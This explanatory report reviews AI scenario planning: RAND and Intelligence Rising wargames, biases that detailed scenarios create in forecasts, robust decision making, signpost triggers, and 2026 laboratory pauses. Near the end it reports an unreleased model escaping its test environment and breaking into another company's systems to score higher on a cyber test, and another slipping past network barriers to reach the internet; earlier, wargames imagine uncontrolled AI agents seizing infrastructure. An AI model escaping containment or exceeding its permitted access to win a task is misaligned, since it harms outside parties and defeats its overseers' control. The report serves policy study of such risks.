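|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| An AI that nobody controls | Lock down networks around the world before it spreads | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its help to contain an AI. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. In the second briefing, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories,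 for reasons nobody knew. Any committee that had recommended confronting China would now need its cooperation.

Players said that the government had no detailed plan for such an attack and could not examine an unfamiliar AI system quickly enough. They also wanted backup communications, a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, and a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them. These are among the most useful results from any of the games because officials can check them afterwards, regardless of how well anyone acted. For example, they can check whether a government has a list of power stations to disconnect.

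Nobody in these four runs played China or the AI, so the players faced disagreement from colleagues and a change in the facts, but no opponent who could adapt to their plans. Intelligence Rising is a better test of how a rival might respond, though the RAND format is better for showing what a group of officials would need in the first hours of a crisis.

A later RAND report covers loss of control over AI more broadly, drawing on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Each game used one of five scenarios. Two concern energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the other three are called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. In all five, AGI advances faster than governments can regulate it, and players must work out an immediate and a longer-term response. The players thought institutions would need new capabilities and response plans written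 in advance to get through a period when the economy, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might all fail.

Other reports in the series describe more specific gaps. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games in which an AI-designed virus escapes and starts a pandemic. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to act, and found that state officials might be the first to face an attack, without clear communication from Washington.

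RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could eliminate jobs faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also pointed out that income tax would bring in less just as more people needed support. The report recommends that legislators authorise emergency payments in advance, to start when job losses pass a set level. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games held from October 2025 to February 2026. The two totals can't be added together because the reports cover overlapping periods and at least one scenario appears in two of them.

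Across these crises, players or the reports repeatedly call for governments to be able to examine AI systems themselves instead of relying on what companies tell them. That agreement is encouraging, but RAND's method is likely to produce long lists of needs. Its notetakers look for missing capabilities and playbooks, and players can ask for another capability without giving anything up. RAND could give some groups a fixed budget and see which capabilities they still request. It could also tell other groups that the government already has a fast AI analysis team, to see whether they make better decisions.

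### Who plays

Most players of Intelligence Rising came by word of mouth from groups already interested in AI strategy or its risks. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Their actions are therefore better informed, but the sample is unusual. One might expect such people to be more willing than a typical executive to delay a dangerous system, so it is more striking that nobody did than it would be if the players had never thought about safety.

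The results for China deserve much less weight because they mainly show how the players imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players acting as the Chinese government usually took safety seriously and behaved more predictably than the American team. Of the games, 21 took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and no in-person games were held in China. Most players were from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Even American players found it hard to switch from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

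RAND has recruited more people with relevant experience. Smith and colleagues count 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts among the 50 players in their four runs. The mix varied from 11 officials and no analysts in one run to one official and 11 analysts in another. Even with experienced players, a game still differs from a real crisis because the players don't have to live with the results of decisions such as shutting down the power grid.

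Players also bring their beliefs about AI, so a different group could give different advice after the same briefing. In *Two Moonshots*, another RAND scenario, China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who mainly feared falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or slowing down China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China.

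### Whether the results come from the rules

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising share most of their rules, so several of the results that recur across them could reflect those rules rather than how a real transition would go. If a board game gives one side twice as many pieces, that side will usually win, and playing it a thousand more times will not show that the same side would win a war.

| Recurring result | Rule that may help to produce it | Possible test |
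|---|---|---|
| Governments act too late | Companies race ahead and create new problems unless governments act first | Slow down AI progress or give governments more actions |
| Races end badly | Each team's AI needs its own successful safety roll | Let a safe AI contain an unsafe one |
| Someone breaks the agreement | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply | Wait for players to think of cheating themselves |
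| The United States struggles to nationalise AI companies | The American team may have to pass extra political and legal checks | Use the same checks for both countries |

The safety rolls show how strong such an effect can be. If each team's AI has a 70% chance of being safe and one team deploys, the chance of a good ending is 70%. If three teams deploy and one unsafe system is enough to ruin the outcome, the chance falls to 0.7³, or about 34%, so races end badly most of the time even if all the players are careful. Similarly, if four parties sign an agreement and each has a 20% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so broken agreements can be common in the game even though most players keep their word.

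A rule can still be realistic. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that players would face large changes while world politics remained familiar. They later found the pace surprisingly accurate. The rule that one unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster may also hold in the real world. But these claims need evidence about AI progress or alignment from outside the game, and playing more games doesn't provide it.

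The finding that nobody delays deployment is harder to trace to a single rule. One possible reason is that teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting may mean never deploying it. Researchers could test this by hiding the number of turns from the players. A small number of games could also miss rare delays. If 40 games reached this choice and each had a 7% chance of a delay, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.93⁴⁰).

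The records are also incomplete, because facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. The published patterns come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and would like other teams to build their own games and compare the results. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one candidate, a game about how AGI changes relations between countries. A result that appeared in both games would be less likely to come from one team's assumptions, although both teams are Western and may share many assumptions.

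A more direct test would change one rule at a time. Researchers could randomly assign 40 similar groups, 20 to a game with fast AI progress and 20 to the same game with slow progress. If governments fell behind in 18 of the fast games and only six of the slow ones, the speed of progress would explain most of the result. If they fell behind in 18 and 17, the cause would have to be something else, such as the limit of two policy actions a turn or the players themselves. Repeating the test with serving officials, or with players in China, would help separate those explanations. At the average length of an Intelligence Rising game, 40 games would take a little under 190 hours.

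Some of the data for a rougher comparison may already exist. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which sets out ways to govern advanced AI, and left the games that used it out of the 43. If government teams acted earlier in those games, their slowness in the older ones came partly from having to invent every policy on the spot.

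## What scenario exercises do to people's judgement

A scenario exercise about AI can change someone's opinion, but the new opinion is not necessarily more accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on other topics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on how well experts predict political events. Experts estimated the chances of various futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy, then worked through increasingly specific scenarios and estimated again. In one scenario, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers its options with the United States.

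Only one of several mutually exclusive futures can happen, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. According to a summary by Econlib (2006), the experts' first estimates added up to about 100%. After the scenario exercise, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%. The experts also raised the probabilities of events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

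Probabilities that add up to 158% are a mistake whatever happens to Canada. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because an exercise that makes a break-up seem more likely will improve forecasts if the country breaks up. Quebec came close to leaving in October 1995, when 49.4% of its voters supported sovereignty. If they had won, the same exercise might have looked very useful.

The specialists who made the largest errors were "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, dismissed the strange scenarios and so avoided the mistake. But foxes usually predict better, which is the book's main finding. According to a review by CXO Advisory, the hedgehogs' bold predictions did not make up for their inaccuracy. An organisation that invited only hedgehogs to its workshops might therefore get more consistent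 probabilities but less accurate forecasts.

### Why a described future seems likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain such inflated totals in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death in a road accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" means the same as "death in an accident", but people tend to judge the longer version more likely. The details remind them of possibilities they had forgotten and draw attention to ones they already knew.

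In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 52 experienced doctors at Tel Aviv University. The doctors all read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
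| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Each doctor answered only one question, so none contradicted themselves, but every group gave a higher figure than medical records supported. The estimates add up to more than 100% only when there are more than two possibilities. When 149 medical students judged the same patient, half estimated his chance of surviving his stay in hospital and half his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

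A simple formula shows why. Let s be the support for a possibility, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems when someone thinks about it. The judged probability of a possibility H is then

s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(not H))

Suppose that AI progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and that each future has a support of 3 when someone considers it by itself. A person asked only about a stall lumps the other three together as "no stall". If that vague category has a support of 5, instead of the 9 its three futures have when considered separately, the judged probability of a stall is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. Asking about each of the other futures in the same way also gives 37.5%, so the four probabilities total 150%. The probabilities of "stall" and "no stall" are 3 ÷ 8 and 5 ÷ 8, which must add up to 100%.

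Tversky and Koehler found that the excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies, such as how many patients in a hundred will survive. This helps less with AI, because there is no group of past transitions to count.

More detail can also change decisions. In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Half saw sinusitis named as a possible diagnosis, and the other half saw sinusitis and four more serious conditions. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible, but 20% of the first group recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of the second. The extra scans were not necessarily a mistake, since the longer list may have reminded students of a danger they had neglected. Similarly, a detailed story about a stolen AI model could lead a minister to overrate the risk of theft or take it seriously for the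 first time.

### Scenarios as a cure for overconfidence

Making other futures seem more likely could improve the judgement of someone who is too sure of one. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, argues that scenarios work by using one set of biases to counteract another. One of these biases is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that the combination can never be more likely. Because of this fallacy, a vivid story may persuade an overconfident manager to consider a future they had ruled out.

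In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement. They found only three, by Schoemaker, by Kuhn and Sniezek, and by Meissner and Wulf, and all three used students as participants.

| Experiment | Participants | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
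| Schoemaker (1993) | MBA students | Ranges around forecasts of, for example, profit margins | Wider ranges, so less confidence |
| Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) | Psychology undergraduates | Confidence in fifty-year forecasts of, for example, world population | More confidence than a control group |
| Meissner and Wulf (2013) | Students | Framing bias and participants' ratings of their own decisions | Less bias and higher ratings |

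The first two results conflict. Phadnis and colleagues suggest this may be because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students knew more about their subjects, which they had chosen themselves. Neither result shows whether the forecasts improved. If a manager predicts a market share of 18% to 22%, then widens this to 14% to 27% after reading scenarios, the new range is better only if the old one was too narrow. To find out, researchers would have to collect many such ranges and count how often the true figure fell inside them. If the managers were supposed to be 90% sure, about nine in ten ranges should contain the true figure.

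Meissner and Wulf's result on framing is the easiest to count as a benefit. Framing bias makes people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for instance when a surgeon says an operation has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Reducing it makes choices more consistent, whatever happens later. The participants' high opinion of their decisions is much weaker evidence of a benefit, because people who have worked hard on an exercise may want to believe it was worthwhile.

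One field study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues note that successful firms may simply be more likely to adopt it.

### What transport experts changed their minds about

Phadnis and colleagues ran three experiments with people who make or advise on real investments. At a state transport department and a seaport, American transport executives, officials and other experts judged which roads, railways and other projects deserved money over the next 30 years. They answered the same questions before a workshop, after a morning working with one scenario, and after seeing how each project fared in all the scenarios.

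Experts changed many of their judgements during the workshops, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At the transport department, 55% of 343 judgements had changed by the end, either in the recommendation or in how sure the expert was of it. At the port, 70% of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after, because some experts had become surer and others less sure.

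Changes of mind tended to follow the scenario each expert had studied. The port's experts voted on which projects would be useful or wasteful in that one future. When they changed their minds about a project voted useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all projects. For projects voted wasteful, 69% of the changes were against. The organisers had randomly assigned experts of each type to scenarios, so two similar people could leave the morning session favouring different projects because they had read about different futures. Because the experts' own votes decided which projects counted as useful or wasteful, part of the result may come from people wanting to stay consistent with what they said an hour earlier.

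Reading a single story about AI is risky because it can change which policies a reader favours without showing whether that future is likelier than others. A minister who studied only a sudden take-off in AI capabilities might come to favour emergency powers, while a colleague who studied only a stall in progress might come to favour subsidies.

Scenarios also had less effect on people who were already certain. In both places, the experts who started out most confident changed about 36% of their judgements after working with one scenario, compared with more than 70% for everyone else. If scenarios are meant to reduce overconfidence, they seem to work least well on the people who may be most overconfident. The scale could explain part of this difference, because someone who is already certain that a project is good can't become more favourable to it.

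The third experiment, at a federal transport agency, found a more practical change. Its 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure, from border crossings to ports. The share of answers that favoured committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This shift towards flexibility is a sensible response to several very different futures.

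None of the three experiments had a control group, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed without the scenarios. People who answer the same question twice often give different answers, especially if they have to choose between "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". If 40% of the transport department's answers would have changed anyway, the workshop would account for only 15 percentage points of the 55%. The experts also used the scenarios once and had no responsibility for the final decisions, whereas Shell's managers have used scenarios for decades and are responsible for the investments they make.

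### Making the numbers add up

If experts give probabilities that add up to more than 100%, a planner can scale them down. Suppose the experts consider four futures, exactly one of which must happen, and give them probabilities of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. These add up to 130%, so the planner divides each by 1.3 and gets about 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%.

The new probabilities are consistent but not always more accurate. One common measure of error assigns 1 to the future that occurred and 0 to the others, then squares the difference between each of these values and its probability. The squares are added up, and a lower total means a more accurate forecast.

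| Future that happens | Judged | Scaled | Error before scaling | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 31% | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Second | 35% | 27% | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Third | 30% | 23% | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Fourth | 25% | 19% | 0.935 | 0.873 |

Scaling makes the forecast slightly worse if the experts' favourite future happens, and better if any other does. It adds no information about which future will happen. Dividing both probabilities by 1.3 still leaves the first future 1.6 times as likely as the fourth, so scaling can't correct that ratio if the experts got it wrong.

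Scaling also doesn't correct for how the planner has divided up the futures. Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford and asked for probabilities that added up to 100%. Some doctors saw two diagnoses, stomach infection and ectopic pregnancy, plus "none of the above", and gave the last option 50%. Others saw a list that named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same illnesses as "none of the above" on the shorter list. They gave stomach infection 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

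The same thing happens in the AI progress example, where a stall gets 37.5% when the only alternative is "no stall", but 25% when the planner describes all four futures and scales the answers to 100%. Both sets of probabilities are consistent, and the arithmetic doesn't show which is closer to the truth. A team that wanted a stall to look unlikely could describe ten ways for AI to keep improving.

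Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For AI, this would mean describing a stall in as much detail as a take-off. Planners could also ask two groups about the same futures, divided up differently for each group, and see how much their answers differ.

Statistical methods can improve estimates more when several people make them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that the average error in analysts' probabilities fell by 61% after researchers made each analyst's answers consistent and then combined them across analysts. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a well-known technique in which analysts compare the evidence with a list of rival explanations, did not improve accuracy. Combining answers helps because one person's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate, but it cannot remove a mistake that everyone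 shares. Shared mistakes are a particular danger if all the experts have just read the same vivid scenario.

Testing whether an AI scenario exercise improves forecasts would require predictions that can later be checked. Participants could estimate, before and after the exercise, the chance that METR's time horizon will pass 100 hours within a year, while a similar group made both estimates without the exercise. This would be only a partial test, since Sarma and colleagues warn that people who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where experts had no advantage even at shorter ranges, which offers some help in choosing questions. They also propose that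 rival schools of thought agree on bets in advance, which would make it harder for either side to explain away a failed prediction.

### Scenarios that influence what they describe

Published scenarios and forecasts can change events as well as opinions. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast chips were improving, but the semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its official technology roadmaps. Companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind that pace, so they all worked to keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Sarma and colleagues).

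This was mostly benign. Chip-makers, their investors and governments could plan years ahead for the same rate of progress. The forecast could not have been self-fulfilling if physics had ruled it out, but it helped companies coordinate on something they could achieve and mostly wanted.

Forecasts about AI might have a similar effect, with worse consequences. Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic forecasts may speed up AI by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make people complacent. The greater fear is that stories about a race between the United States and China will help start one. The table gives invented values for one country's possible outcomes, and higher numbers are better.

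| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 2 | 1 |

Both countries do best if both slow down, which is worth 3 to each, but a country that slows down alone gets 0. Racing is worth 2 if the rival slows down and 1 if the rival also races. If a government thinks its rival has a 40% chance of racing, slowing down is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average and racing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so it slows down. According to support theory, describing a race in detail can make it seem more likely without any new evidence. If a detailed scenario raises the government's estimate to 60%, slowing down is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so it races. Two governments that read the same scenario could both decide to race, although both would have preferred not to.

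The story's ending could have the opposite effect. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence kills everyone. If a government that believed this lowered the value it places on a race between both countries from 1 to 0, racing would be worth 0.8 and slowing down 1.2, even with a 60% chance that the rival races. The story's effect therefore depends on whether officials mainly remember that China stole an American model or that nobody survived. Researchers could measure this by asking people, before and after they read the story, how likely a race is and how bad it would be.

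Popular stories may also make people overlook other possibilities. Avin warns that well-known fiction about AI can fix people's attention on extreme futures, and uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for debates that swing between utopia and disaster. A forecast rewritten to be more engaging could similarly distract people from the duller possibility that AI becomes very capable but spreads slowly.

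A warning that prevents the event it predicts will look like a bad forecast. In *AI 2027*, China steals a leading model in February 2027. If an American company reads the scenario, improves its security and stops a real theft, the prediction will count as wrong even though it was useful. It will also count as wrong if nobody ever tries to steal the model. Anyone grading such forecasts therefore needs to record how people responded to them as well as whether the events happened.

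## Turning scenarios into decisions

A government that receives a warning about AI has to decide what to do before it knows whether the warning is right. Robust decision making is a method for making such decisions. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would serve people well across many futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. They look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in many futures rather than best in one.

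### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Planners first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control and the measures by which they will judge the result. They then build a computer model of how these affect each other. For AI, an action might be training inspectors, an uncertainty might be the speed of AI progress, and a measure might be the number of people out of work. The work then goes in a loop:

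1. Propose a plan.
2. Run it through hundreds to millions of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. Search for the futures in which it does much worse than another plan would have done, and find out what they have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those futures, and run it again.
5. When revision stops helping, describe the futures in which the plan still fails, so that decision-makers can choose whether to accept that risk.

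Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed level of effort was robust, from staying on course to a crash programme. After rejecting several candidates, they reached a plan that set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost rose too high. It did well in a wide range of futures under four sets of values. They then asked colleagues playing the interested parties to invent surprises, and tested the plan against those.

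*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to use models without relying on a best estimate of the future. A computer can also test plans against far more futures than a workshop can. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested ways to meet water shortages in the Colorado River basin against about 24,000 possible futures. But hydrologists understand rivers fairly well, and nobody has a comparable model of society after AGI. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. Even so, running more futures will not reveal a danger if the model omits the process behind it, such as people gradually losing influence.

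### Three plans and three futures

To compare plans, Lempert and colleagues use regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. When the measure is cost, it is

regret = cost of the plan in a given future − lowest cost of any plan in that future

Suppose a government is choosing among three plans for AI: prepare late, once the effects are obvious; prepare early, by building everything now; or prepare in stages, starting small and expanding when agreed signs appear. The invented costs below include spending on preparation and the harm each plan fails to prevent, with regrets in brackets.

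| Plan | AI progress stalls | Steady progress | Rapid takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare late | 0 (0) | 10 (6) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Prepare early | 8 (8) | 5 (1) | 20 (0) | 8 |
| Prepare in stages | 3 (3) | 4 (0) | 26 (6) | **6** |

In a rapid takeoff, preparing late costs 100 and the best plan costs 20, so preparing late has a regret of 80. Preparing in stages has the lowest worst-case regret, although it costs the least only if progress is steady.

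Without agreeing on any probabilities, the government can check which ones would change its decision, as Lempert and colleagues recommend. If a stall and steady progress are equally likely, preparing in stages has the lowest average cost unless the chance of a takeoff is above one in three, in which case preparing early is cheaper. Two ministers who put that chance at 5% and 30% can therefore support the same plan. Preparing late has the lowest average cost only if a stall is very likely. Even if steady progress were impossible, the chance of a takeoff would have to be below about 4%.

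Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest has known faults. One extreme future can decide the result however unlikely it is, and people can manipulate the result by misstating how much weight they give to each future. Even adding a plan that nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose somebody adds a plan of emergency controls that costs 30 in a stall, 30 with steady progress and 15 in a takeoff. Its largest regret is 30, so it would not be chosen, but it lowers the best cost in a takeoff from 20 to 15. That raises the largest regret of preparing in stages to 11, so preparing early becomes the winner at 8. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret mainly to find weak points, and leave the choice to the people involved.

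Some people also have good reason not to want a robust plan. An entrepreneur may accept failure in most futures for a small chance of enormous success. If the leaders of an AI company think this way and a government does not, the two can agree on every entry in the table and still want different plans.

### Switching before the old plan fails

A staged plan needs a way to decide when to move to the next stage. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents adaptive pathways, a method in which planners commit to a few short-term actions and work out in advance what could follow them. Each action is good only up to an "adaptation tipping point", where it no longer meets its purpose. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel's *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (2019) describes drawing the possible routes like a metro map, on which planners can change lines before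 their current one ends.

Planners decide when to change plans by watching signposts, observable signs of which future is arriving. A trigger is the signpost level at which an agreed action starts. It has to come well before the tipping point, because action takes time. After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch took about half a century to complete their new dikes, dams and storm barriers, according to ClimateChangePost.

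Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, work has to start by the time it has risen 30 centimetres, or 10 centimetres if it rises twice as fast.

AI abilities can grow exponentially, so the trigger for action has to be set at a much lower level of ability. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is doubling about every 3.6 months, which means it grows tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. Suppose a government decides to require a licence for AI that can complete 1,000-hour projects. If the law takes a year to pass and put into effect, work on it has to begin when the horizon is 100 hours. If it takes two years, work has to begin at 10 hours, and public models have already reached 27 hours.

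The staged plan works only if the signs of a takeoff appear early enough to act on. If they appear so late that the plan costs 60 in that future instead of 26, its regret there rises to 60 − 20 = 40, and preparing early becomes the better choice because its largest regret is 8. Even a much shorter delay would change the result, since the staged plan is better only while its cost in a takeoff stays below 28.

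Triggers can also fire when they should not. If a false alarm in a stall makes the government build everything, the cost of the staged plan rises by about 5, from 3 to 8. A late alarm in a takeoff raises the plan's cost by 34, from 26 to 60. With these numbers, six false alarms do less damage than one late alarm, so the government should choose a sensitive trigger unless takeoffs are much rarer than stalls.

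### RAND's advice on forecasts and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, important and under-prepared for, and AI planners could do the same. Forecasts would also be more useful if they were conditional, because a minister who knows only that there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date can't tell whether a new law would raise or lower that chance.

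The sign that should prompt action also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in the laboratory, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern before anyone sells it. They want support for research and training to continue regardless of forecasts. Help for workers can wait until job losses or falling wages are measurable, but governments have to build the system for delivering it in advance, because that takes years of legislation and administration.

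Besides the automation of AI research, they suggest watching for AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks alone. If "several weeks" can mean as little as two 40-hour weeks, the trigger is 80 hours. At the present pace, METR's figure would rise from 27 hours to 80 in five to six months, or around spring 2027. A model at that level would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, so the government has to say in advance what success rate it requires.

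When AI reaches such a trigger, Sarma and colleagues want planners to reconsider any policy that assumes AGI is far off. They warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically, because they think thresholds are hard to define in advance and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single result changed policy much.

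The same history also supports firmer triggers. Officials had not committed in advance to act if AI passed those tests, so each result was easy to explain away. A government could make cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as a review that must report within 30 days, but require a deliberate decision to use emergency powers. That would limit the harm from a badly chosen threshold and still force somebody to respond.

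Planners can also rely less on triggers by preparing for dangers that several futures share. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI industry more resilient and finding ways to counter rivals' military AI. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

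### Where AI stands on the OECD's four paths

The OECD describes four scenarios for AI by 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. METR's time horizon could help show which one is unfolding. It measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's figure of 27 hours is already well above the four hours that the OECD's stall scenario allows for mid-2030. But the two figures are based on different tasks, and both use a 50% success rate, which may be too low for a planner's needs.

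If a planner wants 80% success, and the tasks a model can manage at that rate are only a fifth as long, the figure falls to 5.4 hours. Even by that stricter standard, AI has already passed the four-hour stall on software tasks with checkable answers. The evidence is weaker for work whose quality is hard to score, such as the research tasks on which recent models fell short of Epoch AI's standard.

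Progress could slow, but even if time horizons doubled only once a year from now on, they would reach about 330 hours, or roughly eight working weeks, by mid-2030. A government that expects a slowdown should therefore still plan for AI that can take on software projects of that length, though it might fail at half of them.

It is harder to tell whether progress is continuing or accelerating. The rise from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is shorter, but METR also moved to a new and harder set of tasks, which could explain such a small gap. Software results are also of little use for recognising the OECD variant in which AI excels at digital work but never learns to act well in the physical world. For that, planners would need a separate signpost, such as how often robots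 complete unfamiliar jobs in ordinary homes.

### The laboratories' pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, and their decisions show how triggers work in practice. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also describes early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

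On 20 September another model in training used a configuration mistake to get past its network barriers and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since divided its safeguards into three stages, for research, use by staff and public release. It trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a research job stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

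Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would delay it further if safety and security had not improved enough by then. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

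| Measure | Sign that starts it | Who decides | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | A break-in and a possible Critical cyber ability | OpenAI | No, it was a single decision |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the internet | OpenAI | No, it was a single decision |
| OpenAI's automatic stop | Monitors detect internet access | Software, under OpenAI's rules | Yes, until OpenAI changes the rules |
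| OpenAI's stage reviews | A model is due to move to the next stage | OpenAI | Only as company policy |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident; it ends when safety work satisfies the company | Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Training ends on a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | Only as a public promise, which Amodei calls an experiment |
| Proposed 60- to 90-day wait | A model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Regulators could lengthen it | It would if it became law |

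OpenAI paused both times only after a failure. That was tolerable because the models did limited damage, but the makers of a more capable model might not get a second chance. The Critical cyber level is a better kind of trigger because OpenAI defined it before having evidence that a model might reach it. The automatic stop suits its purpose because internet access is easy to detect and a stopped job can be restarted with little loss.

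Deciding whether a whole model is safe enough takes much more judgement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. It wants these documents to become full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, but calls that an aspiration for now.

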